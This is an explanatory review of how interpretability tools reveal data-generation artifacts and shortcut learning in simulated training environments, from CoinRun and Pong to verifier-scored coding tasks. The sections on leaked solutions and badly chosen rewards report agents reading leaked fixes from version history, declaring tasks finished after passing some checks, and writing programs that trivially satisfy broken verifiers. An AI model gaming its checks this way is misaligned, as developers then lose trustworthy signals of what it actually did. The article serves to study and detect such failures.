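# Using interpretability to find data-generation artifacts in simulated training environments

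## Artifacts in simulated training environments and the tools for reading a model

CoinRun is a platform game that researchers use to train game-playing agents. A program generates each level with new obstacles and enemies but always puts the coin, the only source of reward, at the right-hand end. An agent can therefore earn full reward by running right and ignoring the coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by moving the coin and watching their agent run past it.

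The coin's fixed position is an artifact, a regularity in the training data that comes from how the data was generated and not from the task the designer meant to teach. A simulated training environment is any program that generates the situations, responses and rewards from which a model learns, such as a game, a physics simulator for a robot arm, or a sandboxed computer with a coding task. A shortcut is a learned rule that relies on an artifact and fails once the artifact is gone. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the word more broadly, for any decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions.

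An artifact in an environment's training data does not guarantee that a given model will learn a shortcut from it, so a list of artifacts does not show what the model has learned. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several robot-control models on the same two simulated tasks, where each spoken-style instruction always came with its own camera angle. When they swapped the angles, some models acted according to the camera angle and ignored the instruction. SmolVLA, one of the smaller models, did not.

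The two ways to find out are behavioural testing and interpretability. Behavioural testing involves running the model in a changed environment or reading its outputs, without examining its internals. Interpretability involves examining those internals, which are the numbers a network computes between input and output.

### Where artifacts enter an environment

In reinforcement learning, a model acts and receives reward, and training changes it to earn more. *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues, 2024) describes an environment as four parts: a distribution of starting states, the dynamics that turn a state and an action into the next state, the observations the agent receives, and the reward. Procedural generation adds a fifth part, a generator that makes random choices and builds a new level or task from them.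 Each part can have its own artifacts.

Fixed placements come from the starting states. Besides the coin task, Langosco and colleagues built mazes in which the cheese was always in the upper right corner.

Observations can contain cues that are irrelevant to playing well. In a benchmark built on the game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, reward grows as the character moves right, and a scoreboard in the corner of the screen includes a timer. Because the game is deterministic, the timer correlates with progress through the level. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) reports that an agent shown only the scoreboard still reached the full training reward of 5,000. Covering the scoreboard during training raised the mean reward on unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. These gains are modest, and the scoreboard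 was probably not the only misleading cue, since clouds and background textures also move in step with progress.

The dynamics can include a scripted character whose behaviour reveals other parts of the environment's state. In the Atari game Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so the paddle's position roughly indicates the ball's height.

Environments for language-model agents have different parts: a written instruction, a sandbox full of files, and a verifier, which is a program that checks the result and assigns the reward. One hazard is a wrong answer key. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a generated task that asked for (1 − e<sup>−2.99</sup>) × 0.7 to six decimal places. The agent correctly answered 0.664799 but received no reward because the key held 0.664815. The usual check can miss a wrong key. According to *K2-Horizon*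 (2026), if the reference solution and the verifier share a mistake, the reference passes and every correct answer fails.

Leaked solutions are more common. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model across 147 environments and found that 60 of them returned some form of the reference answer to the model, most often through feedback text, metadata or error messages. Coding tasks built from real software projects often leave the fix in the project's version history. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports that agents read that history in between 4.6% and 20.5% of cases before its developers stopped this.

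Artifacts in template wording are harder to see. When a generator writes thousands of tasks from a few patterns, the phrasing or a stray field in the prompt may vary with the answer. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) generated tasks about diagnosing failed training jobs, and an early version leaked the answers through prompt metadata. A simple keyword rule scored a perfect 1.000 on that version and 0.296 after the leak was repaired.

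*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* reports how common such faults were in three pools of generated tasks, as judged by a language model. The judge passed only 35.8% of tasks in the cleanest pool and 3.3% in the worst. The true share of clean tasks may be lower. A second model judged 120 tasks from the cleanest pool without seeing the first model's verdicts, and it agreed with 94 of the 105 "defective" verdicts but only 6 of the 15 "clean" ones.

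### Why reward cannot reveal a shortcut

Take a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that steers towards a target. Let *c* be the intended cue (where the coin lies) and *z* the artifact (where the level ends). Call the policy π<sub>c</sub> when it steers by *c* and π<sub>z</sub> when it steers by *z*, with everything else about the two the same. If *c* and *z* coincide in every state that training produces, the two policies choose the same actions with the same probabilities. They therefore pass through the same states and collect the same rewards:

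$$c = z \text{ throughout training} \;\Rightarrow\; J_{\text{train}}(\pi_c) = J_{\text{train}}(\pi_z), \qquad J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

Here *r<sub>t</sub>* is the reward at step *t*, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and *J* is the expected return, averaged over levels. Neither training more on the same levels nor examining the reward curve more closely changes the equality.

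Something other than reward must then determine which policy the network learns. Langosco and colleagues expect it to learn the easier rule, the one that uses simpler features or offers more frequent feedback. Song and colleagues analyze a small case in which the observation contains the true state twice, once through a matrix that stays fixed across levels and once through a matrix that the generator redraws for each level. On a single training level, a linear policy can put weight α on the first copy and 1 − α on the second, and every value of α produces the same actions, but only α = 1 carries over to new levels. In a one-step version of the problem, they prove that gradient descent, the standard training method, cannot remove the unwanted component introduced by random initial weights.

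Following the artifact earns the same reward as pursuing the intended goal only while the two always coincide. If a few levels break the pattern, the rewards differ, and training can favor the intended goal. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels helped a great deal, but the maze needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, and the agent kept navigating by location until that region was quite large.

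The standard safeguard in machine learning is a held-out set of examples kept back from training. If it comes from the same generator, then *c* = *z* there too and the same argument applies. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with pictures in which stars always appear in the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. A network could sort them by shape, number of white pixels or location, and testing it on new pictures from the same source would not show which rule it had learned. Their network used location, and its accuracy fell to chance when they moved the shapes around. Similarly, any held-out split from Sagtani and Garg's early generator would have contained the same leaky metadata. Even their later split for testing generalization, which had new surface forms, came from one family of generators, a limit they acknowledge.

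To distinguish the two policies, a test has to present the cue without the artifact that usually accompanies it, for example by placing the coin in the middle of the level or by pairing the first task's instruction with the second task's camera angle. Such a test is easy to run and decisive when somebody already suspects a particular artifact. But a generator has too many regularities for anyone to vary them all. The main reason to look inside the model is that doing so might suggest which ones to test.

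### Four kinds of tool

**Attribution maps** answer the question "which parts of this input influenced this output?" The quickest method takes the gradient, ∂f/∂x<sub>i</sub>, which measures how much the output f would move if pixel x<sub>i</sub> changed slightly. The trouble is that the gradient may point towards changes that make no visual sense. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, instead blur one small patch of the frame at a time and record how far the agent's action scores move:

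$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I'_{ij}) \rVert^2$$

where I is the original frame, I′<sub>ij</sub> the frame with a blur around position (i, j), and π<sub>u</sub> the scores before the network turns them into probabilities. Repeating this across the frame gives a heat map. A map shows where the influence comes from, and the viewer supplies the reason. That step can go wrong: Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, show a Pong map that looks like sound play and hides a shortcut.

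**Features** answer "what does the network respond to?" An activation is the list of numbers a network computes at one layer for one input, and a feature is a direction or single unit in those numbers that responds to a recognisable property, such as an enemy or a pit. Single units often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to untangle them. It is a second network that rewrites an activation *h* as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list,

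$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i, \qquad \text{with most } f_i = 0,$$

and its training penalises both a poor reconstruction and too many active entries. A researcher then looks at the inputs that make one entry large and gives it a name. (A natural language autoencoder, a newer relative, turns the activation into text and back.) No prior suspicion is necessary, which is the great attraction. But the name is a guess from examples, and in ordinary CoinRun levels a coin feature and an end-of-level feature would light up on the same frames.

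A **probe** is a small classifier that takes the activations *h* as input and predicts a property the researcher has chosen, such as whether the coin is to the agent's left. Researchers use probes to test whether a particular property can be read from the activations. Probes need labelled examples, which take almost no effort to produce in a simulator because the program already tracks where everything is.

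**Interventions on activations** test whether the output changes when particular information changes. To erase a property, researchers fit a linear probe, subtract from *h* the component along the probe's direction, and repeat until no linear probe can recover the property. They can also copy part of an activation from one run into another, which is called activation patching, or block one part of the network from receiving information from another. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), erasure tests whether the model's behaviour needs the information, while patching tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour.

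### Encoded information and used information

A network may encode a property without its decisions depending on it. A probe may well find the coin's position in an agent that only ever runs right, because the coin's pixels are part of every frame in which the coin is visible. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) argues that high probe accuracy is evidence that the information can be extracted, but not evidence about whether the model uses it. Of the studies reviewed in Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021), some found that probes had identified properties the model used, and others found that they had not always done so. A successful probe for either the intended cue or the artifact therefore does not show that the model relies on it.

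Claiming that a model uses a piece of information takes more steps, and *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) lists four. First, the model must contain the information. Second, its performance must drop when the researcher removes that information. Third, the drop must be larger than the drop from removing the same amount of random information. Fourth, restoring the information should bring performance close to its original level. The third step matters because damaging an activation tends to hurt performance regardless of what information is removed.

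Probing for artifacts raises a problem similar to the one in the equal-return argument. If researchers fit the probe on ordinary training levels, where the coin is at the end of the level, they cannot tell which of the two the probe has learned to detect, and erasing one may erase the other. The data for the probe have to include levels where the coin is somewhere else.

Gerigk and colleagues did this with their robot models. They averaged the model's internal states for each matched pair of instruction and camera angle, then fed in the crossed pairs and measured which average the new state was closer to. Across 21 combinations of model and camera difference, this measure correlated with how often the robot took the shortcut (rank correlation 0.83). This is only a correlation. They then blocked the action-computing part of the network from reading the image, one layer at a time. Doing this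 in the early layers moved the internal state away from the shortcut. In some models, later layers used the instruction to correct the error, but in the shortcut-prone models this correction was weak or went in the wrong direction.

### Artifacts and badly chosen rewards

The failure in CoinRun comes from where the generator puts the coin, not from the reward, which the agent gets only for reaching the coin. In reward hacking, by contrast, the model earns reward without doing the task that the reward was meant to measure, and this can happen even when the data contains no accidental pattern. One experiment in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* gave half the reward in proportion to the number of checks passed. Training reward rose, but scores on outside benchmarks fell. The rollouts (step-by-step records of the agent's attempts) suggested that the main cause was agents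 satisfying some of the checks and then declaring the task finished.

The difference affects whether an investigator can detect the problem from reward alone. The CoinRun agent's reward collapses when the coin is moved, which exposes the shortcut. An agent that exploits a faulty reward function keeps receiving reward wherever the fault remains, so its reward may not reveal the exploit.

The two failures occur together when an environment accidentally rewards the wrong behavior. One generated task in the same paper was to copy a program that compares software version numbers. The original was broken and reported success on every input the agent tried, so the agent wrote a program that always reports success, and the verifier gave it full reward. Zarov and colleagues found a milder case in a task to build an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level code format. Printing "error" for every test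 program earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score. The skewed mix of test cases is an artifact, printing "error" every time is a shortcut, and collecting the points is reward hacking.

Faults like these do not average out like random noise. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that a weak set of tests accepts the same wrong program on every attempt, so it rewards that program every time. Models do not always learn to exploit this. In that paper's experiment, the share of reward going to wrong programs stayed flat throughout training. But a lack of exploitation early in training is little reassurance, because *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) describes classes of verifier fault that surface only as the model improves.

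## Finding which objects on screen an agent relies on

A typical Atari agent receives the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers. If the agent earns its reward from a visible accidental cue, an attribution map will often highlight that cue. In Pong, however, the maps of several agents highlighted sensible places even though the agents depended on the wrong object, and researchers noticed only after they had built a different kind of agent.

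### How to compute a map

Gradient maps take the least computation, because one backward pass through the network gives ∂f/∂x<sub>i</sub> for every pixel x<sub>i</sub> at once, where f is the score of the action the agent is about to take. But Greydanus and colleagues judged them generally poor for Atari agents.

In their own method, the blurred frame is a mixture of two pictures:

$$\Phi(I,i,j) = I \odot (1-M) + A \odot M$$

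Here I is the original frame, A is a blurred copy of the whole frame, M is a soft round spot centred on position (i, j) with values between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The blurred copy shows through inside the spot, and the rest of the frame stays the same. Placing the spot over the ball in Pong smears the ball and makes its location less certain. A grey square would also hide the ball, but it would add new edges and a new shade. Greydanus and colleagues compute one score for every patch of five by five pixels, so they run the network about 256 times for each 80-by-80 frame. Their agents also estimate future reward, so each frame gets a second map for that estimate.

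The blur score has two limitations. It squares the change in the action scores, so a patch that pushes the paddle up and a patch that pushes it down get the same colour. It also blurs only the current frame, so if an agent has a memory, the score mostly misses information that the agent picked up a few frames earlier.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, use layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts at the output and divides it up. The score of the chosen action counts as the total relevance. Each neuron then hands its share back to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

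$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j, \qquad \sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

where z<sub>ij</sub> is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, typically its activation times the connecting weight, and p runs over the pixels. Suppose a neuron holds relevance 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1. The first input receives 6 and the second receives 2. Since nothing goes missing on the way down, the pixel scores add up to the action score, and one can sum them over the ball or the paddle and follow the totals through training.

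A linear model shows how relevance propagation differs from a gradient. If f = w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub>, the gradient is (w<sub>1</sub>, w<sub>2</sub>) on every frame. Relevance propagation gives w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub>, which add up to the output for a particular frame. But a black pixel has the value zero and would never receive any relevance, so for Atari games Lapuschkin and colleagues use a different rule in the lowest layer. In the other layers they follow only positive contributions, so the heatmap doesn't mark objects for counting against the chosen action. Both choices are reasonable, but they affect what the heatmap shows.

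### Cues that maps brought to light

A planted cue is the cleanest check on a saliency map because the researcher knows beforehand what the map should show. Greydanus and colleagues used strong Atari agents as experts and encoded each expert's preferred action in a few "hint pixels" at the top of every frame. They then trained new agents to predict the expert's choice, with random values in the same pixels for a control group. After three million frames, every agent scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The saliency maps differed clearly between the groups in all three games.

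They also showed 31 students videos of one agent from each group and asked which had the more robust strategy. Without maps, 11 students chose the control agent and 15 chose the agent that had learned from the hints. With maps, 18 chose the control agent and 8 chose the other. Even with maps, 13 students answered wrongly or could not tell, although the cue sat by itself at the edge of the screen. Scrambling the hint pixels would presumably also have distinguished the two groups of agents, but only someone who already suspected those pixels would have thought to try it.

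Song and colleagues noticed the timer in *Sonic the Hedgehog*, which nobody had planted, because their maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard. The maps also highlighted the scenery, which moves backward as the character moves forward. To test the maps, they trained new agents with only the scoreboard visible and with the scoreboard covered, and the results supported the maps. The gains from covering the scoreboard were at least twice the standard deviation between training runs. These experiments show that an agent can learn from the scoreboard alone and that its presence does some harm, but they don't show how much the original agent depended on it. Measuring that would require covering the timer while the original agent plays.

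Lapuschkin and colleagues studied an agent that scored above human level in Video Pinball. The game simulates a pinball table, where the player uses flippers to keep the ball in play and can also nudge the table. Too much nudging causes a "tilt", which the game penalises. The clue was that the flippers had dropped out of the agent's maps, which after long training had narrowed to a few pixels around high-scoring switches.

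The researchers then reviewed the games in which these maps occurred. The agent never used the flippers. It nudged the ball towards a pipe at the top right and sent it through exactly four times, which earns an extra ball. During these passes, the relevance lay on the pipe, the ball and a row of icons that count the passes. After the fourth pass, the relevance moved from the icons to another pipe at the top left. The agent then sent the ball through that pipe repeatedly, always nudging slightly too little to cause a tilt.

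The artifact is in the simulated dynamics, since a real pinball machine would tilt after a few strong shoves. The problem can't be detected from the score, because the trick works in every game until somebody changes the nudging limit. A patient viewer could have seen from the recordings alone that the flippers were idle, but the map gave the researchers a reason to look and also showed what the agent was using to keep count.

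### The Pong case

Greydanus and colleagues had already reported a shortcut in a Pong agent that beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. While the agent lined up this shot, the saliency map highlighted the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent was exploiting a deterministic game and had overfitted to one opponent. This may be right, but the agent had a memory, and a map of the current frame would miss a ball that the network had been tracking. When the researchers shrank the memory's contents by 1% instead, the effect on the agent's choice was largest just before the ball reached the paddle.

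Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that the agent relied on something more specific, the opponent's paddle. To measure how closely the paddle follows the ball, they let a random player run for 100,000 frames and recorded both heights every tenth frame. The Pearson correlation was 99.6% and the Spearman rank correlation was 99.5%, so an agent that watches the paddle instead of the ball loses almost no information about the ball's height.

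Maps of their deep agents showed no sign of this. For agents trained with two different algorithms, the maps highlighted all three moving objects (the agent's own paddle, the ball and the opponent), as one would hope for a player that watches the ball and aims past the opponent.

#### Reading the shortcut from a decision tree

The discovery came from an agent that Delfosse and colleagues had designed to be readable. They call it a Successive Concept Bottleneck agent, or SCoBot, because all information must pass through layers of named quantities before it can affect an action. An extractor lists the objects in the frame with their positions, sizes and colours. Fixed functions then compute quantities such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one. A small neural network learns by reinforcement to choose actions from these numbers, and an algorithm called VIPER converts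 the trained network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. In a skiing game, for instance, one question is whether the left flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally, and if it is, the agent steers right.

The tree for Pong tested the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball. This led the researchers to look more closely at how the opponent moves, and they found that it follows the ball, a behavior they describe as previously unknown. They suggest that an agent might rely on the opponent's paddle because the game draws the ball with a flicker, which may make the paddle a more reliable cue.

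The finding so far concerned only the tree, so Delfosse and colleagues checked the deep agents too by running both kinds of agent on altered versions of Pong. In NoEnemy, the opponent is invisible but keeps playing. In LazyEnemy, the opponent is visible but stops moving after returning the ball, so its height no longer indicates where the ball is heading.

In ordinary Pong, the deep agent averaged 16.4 points and the tree agent 17.2, compared with 14.6 for a human player and −20.7 for random play. Both agents fell to the level of random play when the opponent was hidden. Dillies and colleagues report that performance also drops when the opponent stops moving.

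Hiding the opponent would be a weak test by itself, because every training frame includes an opponent and a deep network might fail on frames without one just because they look strange. LazyEnemy is less open to this objection, since all the usual objects are on screen and only their relation has changed. Together, the two tests are good evidence that the deep agents used the opponent to locate the ball.

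No tool applied to the deep network had revealed the shortcut. The researchers found it by examining an interpretable agent, and only then knew what to test in the deep network. This can work because the artifact is in the environment, so any agent that trains there is exposed to it. An investigator who cannot interpret a large model could train a small, interpretable one on the same tasks and use its rules to list possible shortcuts. These would still need testing on the large model, which may have learned something else.

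#### Repairing the agent

Delfosse and colleagues repaired the tree agent by deleting the opponent from its list of objects, so it had to rely on the ball instead of the opponent's height. The new agent could play both ordinary Pong and NoEnemy, and it averaged 17.5 points in the ordinary game, about the same as before. It won by returning steep shots that the opponent has difficulty catching, so the task never required seeing the opponent. A network that works from raw pixels has no object list to edit, so its developers would have to paint the opponent's paddle out of the training frames or reprogram the opponent to stray from the ball occasionally.

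The readable agent also has limits. Delfosse and colleagues took the object positions from the emulated console's memory, where they are nearly perfect. When they dropped 5% of detections and added a few pixels of noise, agents that kept the neural network instead of the tree still learned comparable policies in eight of nine games. The choice of vocabulary is a harder problem. A cue missing from the list of objects and relations cannot influence the tree, which protects the tree agent but also prevents researchers from finding the cue by reading the tree. For example, researchers could not use a SCoBot for *Sonic* with no entry for clouds to learn whether a pixel-based agent steers by them.

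Naming the objects also doesn't show which one an agent relies on when two always move together. Dillies and colleagues built a program that reads a game's memory and searches for simple formulas to predict how each value changes. On Pong, it made a mistake similar to the agents'. It concluded that the opponent's speed equals the ball's vertical speed, because the two match in the vast majority of steps and the real rule, to move towards the ball, is more complicated. Passive observation was not enough to find that rule, even with access to every variable in the simulator. One remedy they propose is to change the ball's speed in memory and check whether the opponent's movement changes directly with it.

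### What a map leaves out

A good decision shouldn't depend on a timer or a row of hint pixels, so any mark on them in the map is suspicious. A mark on the opponent's paddle in Pong is ambiguous, because it looks the same whether an agent uses the paddle to aim, as a sound player might, or to locate the ball, as the agents did.

Researchers have tended to supply their own explanations for why a saliency map highlights an object. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about the behaviour of game-playing agents. Those 11 papers made 46 claims, 40 of which proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned. Only three came with any further experiment. Some were hard to test even in principle, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

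A game keeps an internal state, such as the positions of the objects and the current score. It draws that state as pixels, which the network turns into action scores. Atrey and colleagues object to saliency maps because blurring changes the pixels after the game has drawn them. This produces pictures that no state of the game would give, so the network's response to them may mean little. Explanations of behaviour are also usually about parts of the state, such as tunnels, enemies and distances. Atrey and colleagues therefore changed the state and let the game draw the new frame. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games in which the experimenter can set every parameter.

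Atrey and colleagues first tested a well-known claim that agents playing Breakout learn to aim at tunnels. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks, and strong agents dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball can bounce around behind it. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at it. If the claim were true, the highlight should move with the tunnel. They shifted the bricks sideways, and the highlight grew weaker when the tunnel moved left and stronger when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the other side as well did not restore the pattern. The general claim fails for this agent, although the agent might still respond to tunnels in the places where it usually digs them.

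The second test is closer to the *Sonic* case. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright on the map as the agent's own figure. Amidar is deterministic, so the score could serve as a guide to where the agent is on a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways:

- they reset it to zero every few steps;
- they replaced it every few steps with a random number;
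- they froze it for the whole game;
- they started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

The agent's total reward changed under all four alterations, typically because the agent died early, and erratic scores clearly hurt its performance. The map had therefore highlighted something the agent used. But the score's brightness on the map barely differed between versions. The correlation between the change in brightness and the change in reward was between 0.04 and 0.27, and was statistically significant for only one of the four. For someone looking for artifacts, the location of the highlight was worth following up, but its brightness didn't indicate how much harm the cue could do.

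The third test found that enemies in Amidar did not reliably light up as they came near the player, although they had seemed to, as if the agent were watching for them. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and brightness was weak for all five enemies, and its sign varied between them. Moving the enemies closer or further away did not reliably change their brightness.

Atrey and colleagues used one network design, one training method and two games, so their experiments cannot show how often saliency maps mislead. But the problems appeared with all three kinds of map they tried, which were based on gradients, on blurring and on masking whole objects.

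#### Attribution over named inputs

Some of the difficulty comes from working with pixels. In *Gradient Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, Fuhrer, Tessler and Dalal (2025) applied attribution to agents in MiniGrid, a simple grid world whose observations describe the type and colour of the object in each cell rather than pixels. The room contains a red, a green and a blue ball in random places, and an instruction names the one to pick up. During training, a red box stands beside the target ball. The box is an artifact because an agent could ignore the instruction and go to the ball next to it. The researchers trained a neural network and an ensemble of decision trees, and also tested them with the box beside a wrong ball and with no box.

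They then computed SHAP values, which build on the Shapley value from game theory. The idea is to reveal the inputs to the model one at a time and record how much the output changes when input i appears, averaged over all the orders in which this could happen:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where N is the set of all inputs and v(S) is the output expected when the model knows only the inputs in S. Unlike the blur score, φ<sub>i</sub> keeps its sign, so it separates evidence for an action from evidence against it.

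Both agents picked up the red ball as the last action of a successful run, but the attributions suggested that they did so for different reasons. For the tree ensemble, the ball had the largest positive attribution and the instruction the next largest, while the box had almost no weight. The neural network relied mainly on the cells around the target, and both the instruction and the box counted against the action.

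Fuhrer and colleagues take the network's pattern as a sign that it relied on spurious correlations. This is plausible, but the values do not show that it followed the rule "go to the ball beside the box". If the box had guided the agent to its target, one might expect it to count in favour of picking up the ball. The values also cover only one action. The results with the box relocated are better evidence, and the trees did outperform the network there. But the trees also outperformed it with the box in its usual place, so the artifact does not explain the whole gap.

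#### Failing to see the right cue, or failing to use it

A map also doesn't show where in the network the failure occurs. The network may never extract the ball's position, or it may extract the position but act on something else. Hüyük and colleagues separate these failures by splitting an agent into a recognition part, which turns the image into features, and a decision part, which turns features into actions. They move the agent to a changed environment and retrain only the decision part. The decision regret is the performance this recovers, and the recognition regret is the further gain from training the whole agent in the new environment.

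One experiment added a frame counter, drawn as a progress bar, above a deterministic version of Pong. An agent could learn to play from the counter alone by memorising which move to make at each moment. When the start of the game was then varied so that the counter no longer matched the play, an agent that saw only the counter lost 0.954 on a scale where the largest possible loss is 1. Recognition regret made up 0.737 of this loss, which is unsurprising because the agent's features could hold no information about the ball.

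An agent that saw the full screen, including the counter, lost 0.655, of which 0.652 was decision regret. Its features contained the information it needed to play from the new starting positions, but its decision layers depended on the counter. When Hüyük and colleagues hid the counter from an otherwise identical agent, it lost only 0.001. All of these agents had been close to perfect in training.

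A map might highlight the counter in either of the first two agents, but the agents need different repairs. Retraining the decision layers on varied starts recovers nearly everything in the agent that saw the full screen. The other agent needs new features, which changes to its later layers cannot supply.

### Using maps to generate suspicions

Atrey and colleagues recommend using maps as an exploratory tool, and maps used this way can expose faults that nobody was looking for. Some of the agents that Greydanus and colleagues trained on Ms. Pac-Man played badly. The maps for these agents highlighted the corridors, which change appearance as the player eats the dots in them, but not the ghosts or the player's own figure. The researchers then checked the reward and found that the environment gave no direct penalty for being caught by a ghost, which explained why the agents did not rely on the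 ghosts.

The main practical obstacle is the number of maps, since each covers one frame and a single game can last thousands of frames. Lapuschkin and colleagues address this with spectral relevance analysis, which shrinks the maps to a common size and groups them by similarity. It also indicates how cleanly the groups separate, so a person needs to look at only a few distinct patterns.

They demonstrated it mainly on photographs. One image classifier had four ways of recognising a horse, and two of them relied on a source tag, a line of text that appears in about a fifth of the horse pictures. Cutting out the tag weakened the classifier's decision, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

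The grouping also revealed a problem that the researchers had missed when they inspected maps by eye for all 20 categories of a second network, a deep one. This network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding that the software adds at the edge of each image to make it square. A different style of padding strongly changed the network's output. This kind of sorting suits cues that stand out in only some maps, so it would probably not have helped in Pong, where the opponent's paddle routinely lights up.

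## Examining learned features in procedurally generated levels

An attribution map marks a place on the screen but doesn't show what the network recognised there. In 2020 a team led by Jacob Hilton tried to identify this for a CoinRun agent by splitting one layer of its network into features and naming each one. One feature responded to coins and raised the agent's estimate of its own success. But other researchers moved the coin and found that the same agent runs past it unless it is at the end of the level.

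### How Hilton's team read the network

The agent is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image. Each filter produces a channel, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responded at each position. The agent's input is 64 by 64 pixels and it has no memory, so the game shows the agent's speed as two grey squares in the top left corner. The network outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each action, and a value estimate, which predicts future reward. Because the coin is the only source of reward, the value estimate is roughly the probability that the agent will finish the level.

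Hilton's team worked on the third of five convolutional layers, where they found it easiest to recognise objects. They began by asking how much each activation in that layer contributed to the value estimate. Write A(x) for the layer's activations on frame x and F for the rest of the network, so that the value estimate is V(x) = F(A(x)). The gradient of F at A(x) gives only a local answer, since an activation may matter more or less as it grows from zero. The team therefore averaged the gradient along a straight path from zero to A(x), a method called integrated gradients:

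$$\text{attribution}(x) = A(x) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F\big(\alpha A(x)\big)\, d\alpha$$

The entries add up to V(x) − F(0), so they divide the value estimate among channels and positions. Positive entries raise the estimate of how well the agent will do, and negative entries lower it.

The next step reduced the layer's 32 channels to a handful of features. The team sampled a few thousand frames and arranged the attributions in a matrix M, with a row for each position in each frame and a column for each channel. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates M by a product of two smaller matrices:

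$$M \approx WH, \qquad W \ge 0,\; H \ge 0$$

Each row of H is a feature, which is a mixture of channels, and W records how much of each feature is present at each position. The method can't handle negative numbers, so the team separated the positive and negative attributions and stacked them. Factorising attributions instead of raw activations favours features that affect the value estimate. Most features turned out to be close to a single channel.

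To name a feature, the researchers found the frames and positions where it responded most strongly and displayed those patches side by side. They labelled four features "buzzsaw obstacle", "coin", "enemy moving left" and "agent or enemy moving right". They gave each feature a colour and overlaid it on recordings of the agent playing.

The overlay helped explain the network's mistakes. In one recording, the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single frame because a curved, yellow-brown shape in the background happened to be next to a wall and the network mistook it for a coin.

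#### Checking the labels by editing weights

A label based on examples may be wrong, so the team removed some features and watched what went wrong. If v is a feature's direction in the space of channels, the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{v v^{\top}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

deletes the component along v and keeps the rest. The team built P into the weights of the following layer, which made the agent partly blind to that feature. They then ran each edited agent on 10,000 levels.

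Removing the buzzsaw feature raised the share of levels lost to buzzsaws from 0.37% to 12.76%, while losses to enemies hardly changed. Removing the feature for enemies moving left raised losses to those enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%. Losses to enemies moving right also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%, perhaps because enemies can turn around.

These specific effects are good evidence that the agent used both features. However, when the team made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent lost 32.20% of levels to them, far more than the edited agent lost with the buzzsaws visible. The network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the factorisation did not find.

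Both edits concerned hazards. The team reported no edit that blinded the agent to coins, although such an edit would have been the natural way to test whether the agent was looking for them.

### A shortcut the features exposed and one they did not

The same analysis did expose a shortcut in agents that Hilton's team had trained on only 100 fixed levels. The value estimate rose smoothly from the start of a level to the end, as if the network had memorised how many time steps remained, and the features it used for this detected irrelevant background objects. This pattern suggests memorisation, but so does an ordinary test on new levels. Two such agents completed over 99.9% of their training levels but only 61.8% and 64.1% of new ones.

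A test on new levels can't reveal the coin's fixed position, because every level from the generator shares it. Examining the agent's learned features should have had an advantage here, but the display for the well-trained agent looked normal, with hazards counting against success and coins counting in favour.

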